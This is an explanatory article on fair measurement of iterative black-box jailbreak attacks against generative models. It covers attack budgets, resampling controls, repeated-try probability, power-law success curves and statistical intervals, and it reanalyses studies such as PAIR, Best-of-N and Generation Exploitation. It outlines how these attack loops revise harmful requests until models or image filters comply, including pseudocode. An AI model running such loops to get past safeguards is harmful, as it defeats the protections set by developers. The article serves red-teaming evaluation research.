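# Fair comparison of iterative black-box attacks on generative models: separating search gains from the number of attempts

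## What an iterative black-box attack is and what its success rate counts

Developers train generative models to refuse certain requests, and they often add filters that block others. Researchers test these safeguards by attacking them, and much of this work is now automated. A program sends the model a harmful request, reads the answer, changes the request and sends it again, often dozens of times. Such an attack is iterative because each request can depend on earlier answers, and black-box because the program sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Papers report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of tested harmful requests for which the attack obtains at least one successful answer within its stated limits.

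Both a better search and a larger number of allowed attempts raise the success rate. An attack that reaches 80% with a hundred attempts per request may have used each refusal to improve the next attempt, or it may just have kept trying until one worked, and the percentage alone doesn't show which happened.

### The attack cycle

An attacker with black-box access can send queries to a trained model and get its predictions or generations back, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary calls *query access*. The attacker cannot see the model's weights or internal states, and cannot compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Anyone who uses a commercial model through its public interface has about the same level of access.

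Besides the model under attack, called the target, the cycle usually involves a helper model that writes and revises the requests, and a judge that decides whether a response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) gives the cycle in pseudocode. The program runs the current candidate against the target from a fresh starting state, passes the result to the judge, and stops if the attempt succeeded. Otherwise it collects a criticism of the attempt, passes it and the history to the helper model, and runs the revised candidate from the same starting state, up to K times.

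Even this simple loop needs a counting rule, because the target itself writes the criticism, inside the session of the failed attempt. A failed round therefore uses at least two target responses, although K counts it once. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for comparing attacks on language models, counts every independently generated response as one target call, including refusals, blocked responses and any responses an attack gathers while warming up. A batch of five responses counts as five calls. The protocol counts uses of the helper model separately, as attacker calls, because one method may rewrite a request several times before sending it while another never does. The budget, B, is the maximum number of target calls an attack may make for one harmful request. An attempt (one try at a request) uses one call if the attack is a single message and several if it is a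 conversation.

### Nested search

Many attacks put one such loop inside another. The inner loop revises a request within a fixed setting, such as a starting version or general strategy. When the inner loop runs out of tries, the outer loop changes the setting and restarts it.

```
for k = 1 to K:                          # outer loop
    setting = choose_setting(history)
    request = first_version(goal, setting)
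    for m = 1 to M:                      # inner loop
        response = target(request)       # one target call
        verdict  = judge(goal, response)
        add (setting, request, response, verdict) to history
        if verdict is success: return success
        request = revise(request, response, verdict)
return failure                           # K × M target calls spent
```

With K outer trials of M inner trials each, the attack can make at most K×M target calls per request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) ran two such attacks. One rewrote each request from five starting points, with up to five revisions per starting point, for a cap of 25 responses. The other, PAIR, ran three streams of up to three revisions, for a cap of nine. The final evaluation selected only among the last revisions, which left five candidates for the first attack and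 three for PAIR. A paper therefore needs to report both how many responses an attack generates and how many are considered for the final score.

The same cap can also allow different arrangements of tries. A budget of 25 could be five restarts of five revisions each, one unbroken chain of 25 revisions, or 25 settings with one try each. In the last case, nothing within a setting responds to feedback. If the outer loop also picks settings without using the history, the attack is 25 unrelated tries with no feedback-based search, even though it has the same cap as the long chain.

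### Five requests, four tries each

The invented log below is from an attack that makes four tries at each of five harmful requests, with one target call per try, and continues even after a try succeeds.

| Request | Try 1 | Try 2 | Try 3 | Try 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | – | success | – |
| B | – | – | success | – |
| C | – | – | – | success |
| D | – | – | – | – |
| E | – | success | – | – |

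Five of the twenty responses succeed, a per-response rate of 25%. Only request A succeeds on its first try, so the first-try rate is 20%. Four of the five requests succeed at least once in four tries, which makes the any-of-four rate 80%. All three rates come from the same twenty responses, and researchers have published each kind under the name ASR.

The any-of-four figure is the one that fits the definition above. In the notation of He and colleagues, sᵢ(B) equals 1 if the judge accepts any of the first B responses to request i, and 0 otherwise. For n requests,

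ASR@B = (1/n) × (s₁(B) + s₂(B) + … + sₙ(B)).

For the invented log, ASR@1 is 20%, ASR@2 is 40%, ASR@3 is 60% and ASR@4 is 80%. The curve of ASR against B can flatten but never fall, because a request that has succeeded once stays in the count. If a paper reports an ASR without its B, readers can't tell which point on the curve it is.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that attack success rate (ASR) is usually calculated as the share of goals that an attack meets, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. It adds that a researcher can get a higher ASR merely by choosing an aggregation that makes success easier. The labels in use don't make clear which aggregation a paper has used. Some researchers write "Top-1" for the success rate of the best single template, and others for the share of requests on which any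 of several templates succeeds. If the four columns of the log were four fixed templates, each applied to all five requests, the first figure would be 40%, from the third template, and the second would be 80%.

### Stopping, judging and temperature

Attacks commonly stop at the first success, which uses fewer calls and leaves ASR@B unchanged as long as the same judge stops the attack and scores it. With early stopping, the five requests in the log would use 1, 3, 4, 4 and 2 calls, for a total of 14 and an average of 2.8. Researchers often report this average beside the ASR as a measure of how soon an attack succeeds. However, early stopping changes the per-response rate. The shortened log has four successes in 14 responses, or 29%, compared with 25% in the full log. In a large sample of independent tries, early stopping tends to lower the pooled rate instead, because easy requests end early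 while hard ones use the whole budget and so get too much weight. Estimating the per-response rate therefore requires the full log or a correction for the stopping rule.

An iterative attack uses a judge's verdicts during the search to decide when to stop and what to revise, and a judge also scores the final result. If the same judge does both, the search gets better at producing answers that this judge accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. Nguyen and colleagues recommend separating the roles where possible, and they disclose that in their own study Qwen3-30B both guided PAIR and served as one of the final evaluators. With separate judges, however, a lenient guiding judge can end the search on an answer that the scoring judge rejects, leaving the attack's remaining tries unused.

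Some attacks use an additional model to choose which response is judged. Generation Exploitation, an attack from 2023, leaves the request unchanged and samples eight responses from the target under each of 49 sampling settings, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model picks the most promising response, and the judge evaluates only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that selecting with the scorer instead of the judge lowered the ASR only modestly, so the attack's ASR is close to an any-of-392 rate even though only one response is judged.

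This attack varies temperature, among other settings. Temperature controls how much chance enters when a language model chooses each next piece of text. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely continuation, so repeating a request should produce the same response and add nothing. He and colleagues ran every target at temperature 0, so they tried each fixed template once rather than use up the budget on duplicates. Above 0, the same request can get a refusal on one try and a compliant answer on another. Much deployed software runs above 0. For example, Nguyen and colleagues used 0.8 for two of their three targets because it is the documented default of Ollama, a program for running open models.

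The effect of temperature on an ASR depends on how attempts are aggregated. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled two Llama 2 models repeatedly at many settings, the first-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. Their explanation is that more randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly more, and a slight chance per try can become a substantial one over 49 tries. A paper that reports only the any-of-49 rate would make the higher temperature look like a much more effective attack.

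### Several pictures from one prompt

Image generators often return several pictures for one prompt, which makes it easy to undercount attempts. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called ASR-N, the share of prompts for which at least one of N images gets past the safety checks and shows restricted content. ASR-4 therefore gives each prompt four chances, compared with one under ASR-1. An iterative attack multiplies these chances by the number of rounds. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), each method refines a prompt over 20 rounds and generates three images per round. This amounts to 60 target calls rather than 20, because every independently generated response counts as a call.

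The choice of what to count can decide whether a defence appears to work. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated ten images per prompt and reported both the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image and the share of all images that were unsafe. With a defence called SAeUron, the share of unsafe images fell from 24.74% for the undefended generator, FLUX.1 Dev, to 21.02%, but the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image rose from 53.97% to 57.31%. SAeUron therefore appears to help if the concern is a typical image, but to make matters worse if the concern is a user who keeps generating images from the same prompt.

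### Two questions behind one number

Much of the trouble comes from using a single success rate to answer two questions. Someone responsible for a model wants to know how likely a persistent attacker is to eventually get a harmful answer, while someone who designs attacks wants to know which method searches better.

Any-of-many success is a suitable measure of exposure. An attacker who needs one answer loses little by collecting thirty refusals first, and the harm is the same whether the answer came from a shrewd revision or from luck. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation similarly concluded from its experiments on hijacking AI agents that tests over multiple attempts may give more realistic results. The number of calls allowed in a test still has to match what a plausible attacker could make. Providers limit how fast a customer can send requests, and they warn or suspend accounts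 that look abusive, so a success rate at ten thousand calls would be of little use for judging a service that closed the account after fifty.

An attack success rate (ASR) is a fair basis for comparing methods only if every method had the same opportunity to succeed. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation reported an ASR of 89% against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. (GCG uses gradients, so it is not a black-box attack, but the counting problem is the same.) Chouldechova and colleagues found that Generation Exploitation had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, while GCG had one, generated after 500 steps of optimisation. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but these two figures don't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues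 suggest a more even test, in which GCG could succeed with any of 392 candidates it produced during optimisation.

The number of responses each attack is allowed can change which one ranks higher. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on the open model Vicuna-7B, a fixed-template attack scored 32% with one response per request, while a rewriting attack scored 64% with 25. When each was limited to five responses, the order reversed, with the template attack scoring 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. This does not isolate the effect of the budget, because the rewriting attack lost four of its five starting points as well as 20 responses. Equal numbers of target responses also do not equalise total computation, since rewriting uses additional calls for revising and checking.

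Equal budgets make two attacks comparable with each other, but they don't show whether either attack benefits from using the target's answers. Testing that requires a control that uses no feedback. The simplest is a resampling control, which sends the unchanged request as many times as the attack is allowed calls, with the same sampling settings. The search gain is the attack's success rate minus the control's at the same budget. Suppose the five requests in the invented log were sent unchanged four times each, and three of them succeeded at least once. The control's success rate would be 60%, so the attack's 80% would include a search gain of 20 percentage points. Comparing the attack with the 20% first-try rate would overstate that gain as 60 points.

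## What probability theory says about repeated attempts

The resampling control is more likely to succeed the more tries it makes, even though it doesn't use feedback. When the tries are independent, probability theory gives the size of this increase. It also sets an upper limit on what repetition alone can achieve, which readers can sometimes use to tell from published figures whether an attack did more than repeat attempts.

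### One request, many tries

Suppose that each try at a request uses one target call and succeeds with probability p, and that p is the same on every try whatever happened on the earlier ones. A single try fails with probability 1−p. Because the tries are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is 1−p multiplied by itself k times, or (1−p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

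1 − (1−p)^k.

Nguyen and colleagues work this out for p = 0.01. One try succeeds 1% of the time, and 90 tries produce at least one success about 60% of the time. With 392 tries, the number Generation Exploitation had for each request, the figure is 98%. The target is equally resistant in all three cases. When p is small, 1/p tries give about a 63% chance of at least one success, so halving p roughly doubles the number of tries an attacker needs.

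Both assumptions can fail. The tries are not independent at temperature 0, where k tries are no more likely to succeed than one. A provider that restricts an account after a run of refusals lowers p for later tries, while a search that revises its requests based on the answers is meant to raise it. The formula fits the resampling control well, but it fits an attack only if later tries are as likely to succeed as the first.

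### Why the average first-try rate is not enough

Requests in a test set vary in difficulty, so the first-try success rate does not determine the success rate after ten tries. If every request has p = 0.2, the first-try rate is 20% and the ten-try rate is 1−0.8^10, or 89%. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, both rates are 20%. If half the requests have p = 0.4 and the other half have p = 0, the first-try rate is again 20%, but the ten-try rate is about 50%.

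Nguyen and colleagues warn that applying the formula to an average p does not generally give the right answer. The direction of the error is known, too. Plotted against p, the failure rate (1−p)^k is a curve that sags below the straight line joining any two of its points. Averaging the failure rates of several requests therefore gives a figure at or above the failure rate at their average p, a result known as Jensen's inequality. For independent tries with a fixed p for each request, it follows that

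ASR@k ≤ 1 − (1 − ASR@1)^k.

The two sides are equal only when all requests are equally hard. If the first-try rate is 20%, the ten-try rate of a resampling control can therefore be anywhere from 20% to 89%. Readers cannot work out the control's success rate at the attack's budget from a paper that reports only the first-try rate of the unchanged requests.

### Spreads of difficulty and power laws

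A common way to describe how p varies between requests is the Beta distribution. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1), with a mean of α/(α+β). For Beta(1,9) the density is 9(1−p)^8. The mean is 10%, but most requests lie below it and a few lie far above. To get the failure rate after k tries, average (1−p)^k over this density:

∫ (1−p)^k × 9(1−p)^8 dp = 9/(9+k), with p running from 0 to 1.

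The table compares the resulting success rates with those of a test set in which every request has p = 0.1.

| Tries | Every request at p = 0.1 | Requests spread as Beta(1,9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 92% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 99.1% |

The gap opens because the easy requests succeed early, leaving the hard ones. Among requests that have failed k times, the average chance of success on the next try is 1/(10+k), which is 5% after ten failures and 1% after ninety. Each request's p stays constant in this example, but someone who saw the success rate per round drop from 10% to 1% might conclude that the attack had become less effective.

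When k is large, 9/(9+k) is close to 9/k, so ten times as many tries leave about a tenth as many failures. This is a power law, meaning that the failure rate is proportional to k^(−b), with b = 1 here. For a general Beta distribution, the exponent b is α. For a single request, by contrast, each additional try multiplies the chance of still having failed by the same factor, 1−p, so that chance decays exponentially and eventually falls below any power law.

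Experimenters had found power laws in the averages before anyone had explained them. They turned up both in mathematical problem solving and in Best-of-N, an attack that sends random variations of a request until one works. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the Best-of-N data for 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. On each request taken singly the decay was exponential, as the formula predicts, while the average over requests followed a power law for most of the target models. (They plotted the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is nearly the same as the failure rate once most requests have succeeded.)

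Requests with very small p explain this. After k tries, nearly all requests with p well above 1/k have succeeded and nearly all with p well below 1/k have not. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/k, and it falls only as fast as that share shrinks. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b at large k if and only if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). On one target, Llama 3 8B, the failure rate fell faster than any power law. The attack had succeeded on every request within its budget, so the test set had no nearly impossible requests to slow the decline.

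Independent attempts at requests of unequal difficulty can alone produce a smooth power-law curve of success against budget, so such a curve is not evidence of a good search.

### Estimating success within k tries

In practice p is unknown. Suppose a researcher makes n tries at a request, c of them succeed, and the question is how often at least one of k tries would succeed. Putting c/n into the formula gives a slightly biased answer. A better method is to imagine drawing k of the n recorded tries at random and to work out how often the draw contains no success. Writing C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the estimate is

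1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k).

With n = 100, c = 2 and k = 10, the ten drawn tries miss the first success with probability 90/100. If the first is missed, they also miss the second with probability 89/99. The probability of missing both is therefore 0.81, so the estimate is 19%, compared with 18% from the plain formula with p = 0.02. Averaging the estimates over all requests gives ASR@k for the test set.

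Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the estimator needs at least as many recorded tries as the budget. It also needs the full log, with no early stopping.

A more serious problem for iterative attacks is that the method works only if the order of the tries carries no information. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods whose tries depend on their history, and they name adaptive jailbreak prompting as an example. If a search spends nine tries gathering information and always succeeds on the tenth, then n = 10 and c = 1, and the estimator gives a 50% success rate within five tries when the true rate is zero. The estimate can also be too low. If a search always succeeds on its first try, but the researcher makes it continue and it then fails nine times, the estimated first-try rate is 10% when the true rate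 is 100%.

In an adaptive search, the complete run is the unit that can be repeated independently. The researcher records the call at which each run first succeeds and computes ASR@B as the share of runs that succeeded by call B, averaged over requests. In a nested search, the unit can sometimes be a single restart of the inner loop. If the outer loop draws each new setting at random and uses nothing from earlier restarts, the restarts are independent and the estimator applies to them, with k as the number of restarts. If the outer loop chooses settings based on earlier results, the unit must be the complete run.

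### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

Large budgets are expensive to test, so researchers would like to extrapolate from small ones. Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula with a larger k can underestimate success, because a request with no recorded success gets p = 0 and is predicted never to succeed. For example, a request with p = 0.005 has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 tries but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

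Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER that deals with this by fitting one Beta distribution to the success counts of all requests together. A request with no successes then counts as evidence that p is small, without forcing it to be zero. From the fitted α and the success rate measured at n tries, the main version of SABER predicts the rate at N tries as

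ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if 20% of requests have resisted 100 tries and α is 0.5, the predicted share that will resist 1,000 tries is 20% × (1/10)^0.5, or about 6%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, using three attack methods, two targets (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they collected 10,000 tries per request to get a reliable measure of the success rate within 1,000 tries. They then predicted that rate from a sample of 100 tries per request. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Its largest error was about 6 points, with a predicted rate of 82.5% and a measured rate of 88.6%. Most of the remaining errors were also underestimates. The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the twelve combinations,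 and the predictions were still reasonably accurate in the other three.

In the same experiment, a method that makes random small edits to the request started behind ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack requests, when both were used against GPT-4.1-mini. The random-edit method had overtaken ADV-LLM by 15 tries, and at 1,000 tries its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM under the same judge. The analysis treats every try as independent, and neither method revises its requests after reading the target's answers. The ranking changed because ADV-LLM's chance of success varied more between requests, from fairly good on some to almost zero on others. A reader who saw only the two curves might have concluded that the random-edit method was learning.

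Researchers disagree about whether the exponent is constant. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) measured it on 400 harmful requests and found that it rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. Biroli's alternative model assumes that difficulty has a roughly log-normal spread across requests, with fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution. When both models were fitted on up to 100 tries and extended to 10,000, the failure rates predicted by Biroli's model were typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, while those predicted by the Beta model were wrong by a factor of 1.7 on one target and nearly 2 on another. Most of these experiments added numerical noise inside small open models instead of changing the text of requests, so they don't closely resemble a realistic black-box attack. The disagreement also matters less for moderate numbers of tries, since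 the two models were equally accurate on the smaller target up to about 300 tries.

Biroli adds a caution about small test sets. Every finite set has a hardest request, and once there are enough tries to break it, the curve drops exponentially whatever the wider population of requests looks like. This effect alone may explain some reported departures from power laws. Kazdan and colleagues object to fitting a straight line through success rates on logarithmic axes, because the points all come from the same samples and have unequal errors, and the fitted lines sometimes predict success rates above 100%.

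None of these methods can extrapolate a search that uses feedback. Biroli explicitly says that iterative attacks such as PAIR fall outside the model. The methods can still save calls on the control, which satisfies the assumptions, but measuring the attack at a larger budget requires running it at that budget.

### Three sources of an attack's gain

Unlike a single unchanged request, an iterative attack makes multiple tries, varies the wording and uses the answers. Adding these three features one at a time, with the budget B fixed after the first is added, splits the total gain into the part each one contributes. The rates below are invented.

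| Procedure | Target calls | Success rate | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request, once | 1 | 5% | – |
| Unchanged request, repeated | B | 30% | 25 points from more tries |
| Varied requests, written without seeing any answer | B | 50% | 20 points from variation |
| Full attack | B | 65% | 15 points from feedback |

The search gain is 35 points over the resampling control and 15 points over varied requests without feedback. Both controls match the attack's budget and lack feedback, so a paper that reports a search gain has to state which one it used. Only the comparison with varied requests isolates the gain from reading the model's answers.

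If the variants of a harmful request succeed at different rates that average q, and an attacker draws a fresh variant for each of N tries, all N tries fail with probability (1−q)^N. On that request, fresh variants therefore beat repeating the original wording exactly when q is larger than the original wording's success rate, p. Variation can hurt if most rewordings are worse than the original.

Drawing fresh variants is much more likely to succeed than picking one at random and repeating it. Biroli's formula covers both cases: with N variants and M repeats of each, the chance of total failure is the average of (1−p)^M over variants, raised to the power N. Suppose a tenth of the variants work half the time and the others never work, so the average success rate q is 5%. Twenty fresh variants then succeed at least once 64% of the time, while one random variant sent twenty times does so only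 10% of the time. A researcher whose control repeats a single rewritten request would badly underestimate what variation achieves without feedback, and would attribute the difference to feedback.

No comparable formula exists for feedback, but the ceiling derived earlier gives a partial test. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests with one stream and up to three rounds, using each of three instruction templates for the helper model. The helper has not seen any answer in the first round. If the later rounds were only independent repeats of the first, the three-round success rate could not exceed 1−(1−ASR@1)^3.

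| Target | Template | One round | Ceiling for three independent tries | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 19% | 47% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 17% | 43% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 24% | 56% | 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 28% | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | 31% | 67% | 64% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 35% | 73% | 75% |

On Mistral-7B, all three templates beat the ceiling by 6 to 13 points. On Qwen3-0.6B, the results are close to the ceiling, so repetition alone could explain nearly all of the success. The samples are small, so a measured first-round rate of 24% on 100 requests could easily reflect a true rate of 32%, which would raise the ceiling for that row to 69%. An attack could also beat the ceiling without feedback if it sent stronger requests in later rounds regardless of the answers. Feedback may still have helped an attack that scored below the ceiling, because real repetition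 usually falls short of it.

The same data allow a more direct comparison. Using each of the three templates once takes three target calls and involves no feedback, while using one template with three rounds of revision takes at most three calls. At least one of the three templates succeeded on 48% of requests on Mistral-7B and 66% on Qwen3-0.6B, while one template with revision averaged 59% and 67%. By this comparison, feedback adds about 11 points on Mistral-7B and 1 point on Qwen3-0.6B, which agrees with the pattern in the table. Maple and colleagues were asking a different question and made one pass over the requests, so the figures are suggestive at best, but they do show how much of an iterative attack's success a control with varied requests can reproduce.

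A gain in percentage points also depends on the budget. Suppose each call succeeds with probability 5% for an attack and 2% for its control. The difference in success rate is 3 points after one call, 33 points after 30 calls and 2 points after 200 calls, when both rates are close to 100%. An author could therefore make the same attack look impressive or worthless by choosing the budget. Plotting both success rates against the number of calls avoids this. So does comparing how many calls each needs to reach the same success rate. In this example, the control always needs about two and a half times as many.

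### How much fifty requests can show

The rewriting attack that Nguyen and colleagues ran on Vicuna-7B succeeded on 64% of 50 requests. For a success rate s measured on n requests, the standard error is the square root of s(1−s)/n, which here is 6.8 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points, either way, from 51% to 77%.

Even this interval is somewhat too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the measured rate follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested that approximation on simulated benchmarks. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. At a measured rate of 0% or 100%, the interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval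 is 50% to 76% for 32 successes out of 50 (64%), and 93% to 100% for 50 out of 50.

Separate intervals for the two success rates are a poor way to compare an attack with its control. Both should run on the same requests, so that requests that are easy or hopeless for both drop out of the comparison. Suppose the attack succeeds on 32 of 50 requests and the control on 25. Here are two ways this could happen.

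| Case | Both succeed | Only the attack | Only the control | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same requests | 24 | 8 | 1 | 17 |
| Largely different requests | 16 | 16 | 9 | 9 |

The headline rates are 64% and 50% in both rows. If attack and control were equally good, each request on which they disagree would be equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, would then occur about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur 23% of the time. The top row is therefore fair evidence of a search gain and the bottom row is weak evidence, but readers can't see this difference from the percentages alone. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ask researchers to keep the outcome for each request.

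Chance enters at two levels, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates. One is the choice of requests, since another equally good test set might have been easier or harder. The other is the randomness of the run itself, because the target and the helper model both sample their text. For each request, let a be the probability that a complete run of the attack succeeds within its budget. With n requests and R runs of each, the variance of the measured success rate is

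(V + W/R)/n,

where V is the variance of a between requests and W is the average of a(1−a). More runs reduce only the part that contains W.

A single run cannot distinguish between two extremes that are both consistent with the 64%. If every request has a = 0.64, all the uncertainty comes from the run, and ten runs cut the standard error from 6.8 points to 2.1. If 64% of the requests always succeed and the others never do, repeating the run changes nothing, and only more requests would help a researcher generalise beyond these 50.

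Wang found that when two models answer the same questions in an ordinary benchmark, randomness in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so pairing and averaging together make the comparison much more precise. On a benchmark of 164 programming questions, the smallest statistically significant difference was 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 with either one alone, and between 2 and 4 with both. Averaging may help less when comparing attacks, because a large budget pushes a towards 0 or 1 for many requests, which makes W small even before averaging.

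Repeating a run means redoing the whole procedure, including the helper model's random choices and any warm-up. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request in what they describe as one experiment. They did not repeat any complete run, so they do not claim statistical significance, even for the ranking reversal. Repetition matters most for attacks that use what they learn from one request on the next. A lucky discovery early on can raise the results for dozens of later requests, so an interval that treats those requests as independent will be too narrow.

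### Settings chosen on the test requests

Most attacks have settings, such as the helper's instructions, the number of streams and the number of rounds. A researcher who tries many settings on the test requests and reports the best result will get an inflated figure even when all the settings are equally good. If 36 settings each have a 50% chance of success on any request, the measured rate of one setting on 50 requests has a standard deviation of 7 points, and the best of the 36 will typically score around 65%. On fresh requests, that setting would score about 50%.

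Maple and colleagues tested an attack called bijection learning at 36 settings, with one response per request at each setting. On Mistral-7B, the best setting reached 81% and the average was 16%. The best setting's high score was not just luck, since chance cannot produce a spread that wide and a neighbouring setting reached 80%. But if researchers tune their own attack in this way and run a rival at one published setting, part of the difference between the two results comes from tuning.

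As a remedy, they propose reporting each attack's best rate, its average over settings, and the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded. They also propose measuring sensitivity by dividing the gap between the best rate and the average by the best rate, which gives 0.80 here. Together, these figures are more informative than the best rate alone, but the average and the sensitivity measure depend on which settings the researcher included. Adding ten useless settings would raise the sensitivity measure without changing the attack.

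The share of requests for which at least one setting succeeded was 100% on Mistral-7B and 43% on Llama-3.1-8B, where the best single setting reached only 17%. These combined figures also need care because each rests on 36 responses per request, so the control needs 36 as well. A cleaner way to compare methods is to choose the settings on one group of requests, fix them, and report results on another. Rival attacks, and any control with its own settings, should get the same amount of tuning.

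### What only an experiment can settle

Probability theory can predict little about requests that have never succeeded. If 100 tries at a request have all failed, p may be zero, but it may also be as high as 3%, since a request with p = 0.03 fails 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. Over 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one success is zero in the first case and nearly 100% in the second. Feng and colleagues describe a version of their model in which some share of requests can never succeed, so the curve levels off below 100%. With 100 tries per request, however, the estimate of that share depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution of p among the other requests.

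The shape of an attack's own success curve also cannot show whether feedback helped. A failure rate of 9/(9+k) after k tries arises when p varies across requests according to Beta(1,9) and stays fixed for each request. The same rate arises when all requests are equally hard and the chance of success on the kth try is 1/(9+k), which means the attack gets steadily worse. It can also arise when difficulty varies more widely and the attack improves from try to try. A result above the ceiling for independent tries does rule out plain repetition, but many attacks will fall below that ceiling, where the curve is compatible with a large gain from feedback, no gain, or a loss.

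Each case lacks the control's success rate on the same requests, which takes fairly little compute to measure. For 50 requests and a budget of 25, a resampling control takes at most 1,250 target calls and no attacker calls. A control with varied requests takes the same number of target calls, plus the compute the helper model uses to write the variants.

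## Experiments that repeat the request without searching

A resampling control repeats the request unchanged, with as many tries as the attack gets. Such controls have produced very different results on language models. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each request 50 times and came within five points of the best published attack on the same requests. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeated each request 500 times and, on one target, reached less than a twentieth of their attack's success rate. Differences in the requests, temperature and judge probably explain much of this gap, so the set-up of each experiment matters as much as its result.

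### What two success rates must have in common

In their NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Chouldechova and colleagues begin by distinguishing an attack's measured success rate from the quantity it estimates. That quantity, called the estimand, is the probability that the attack succeeds on a request drawn from some wider population under stated conditions. A claim that one attack is better than another is a claim about two estimands, and the measured rates are only evidence for it.

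They set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. The estimands must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each measured rate must accurately reflect its estimand (measurement validity). An estimand specifies what counts as success, which population of requests is of interest, what access and resources the attacker has, and how the outcomes of several tries combine into one verdict per request. The judge and the test set are practical stand-ins for the true success criterion and the population.

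The comparison of Generation Exploitation (89%) with GCG (31%) is not coherent, because the first rate counts a success if any of 392 attempts works and the second allows only one attempt. Testing a million requests or reporting confidence intervals would not show which attack is better, because these steps only reduce or quantify sampling error, and the two rates measure different things. Using the same benchmark and judge would not fix this either. Chouldechova and colleagues find the same fault in studies that rank kinds of harm by success rate. Unless the requests in each category are equally difficult, such a ranking may be like comparing scores on a beginner's test in one subject with scores on a graduate-level test in another.

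### Settings or tries?

The researchers who introduced Generation Exploitation concluded that certain sampling settings make models more vulnerable. But an attacker who tries 49 settings also gets at least 49 chances to succeed. To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repeated tries, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses at each of the 49 settings for each of the original 100 requests, or 2,401 responses per request. This let them hold the setting fixed and vary only the number of tries. They also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, because the original experiment stopped at 1.0.

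If some settings weakened the model's refusals in general, they should also have raised the first-try rate. On the 13B version of Llama 2, that rate mostly stayed near 20%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore conclude that the higher success rates came from sampling varied answers and counting a request as a success if any of them succeeded, which partly contradicts the original claim. On the 7B version, the first-try rate rose more noticeably with temperature, so the settings may have some effect of their own.

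They then turned to a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, who had tested 17 attacks on eight models. That comparison gave each attack about 50 tries per request but gave the unchanged requests only one. On Llama 2 7B, the unchanged requests scored 31% and the best attack 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unchanged requests 50 times each at temperature 2.0, at least one answer succeeded on 83% of them. The best attack's apparent advantage shrank from 57 points to 5, and most of the other attacks had scored below 60% on Llama 2, well under plain repetition. (The main text names the 7B model for this run, while the appendix names the 13B model.)

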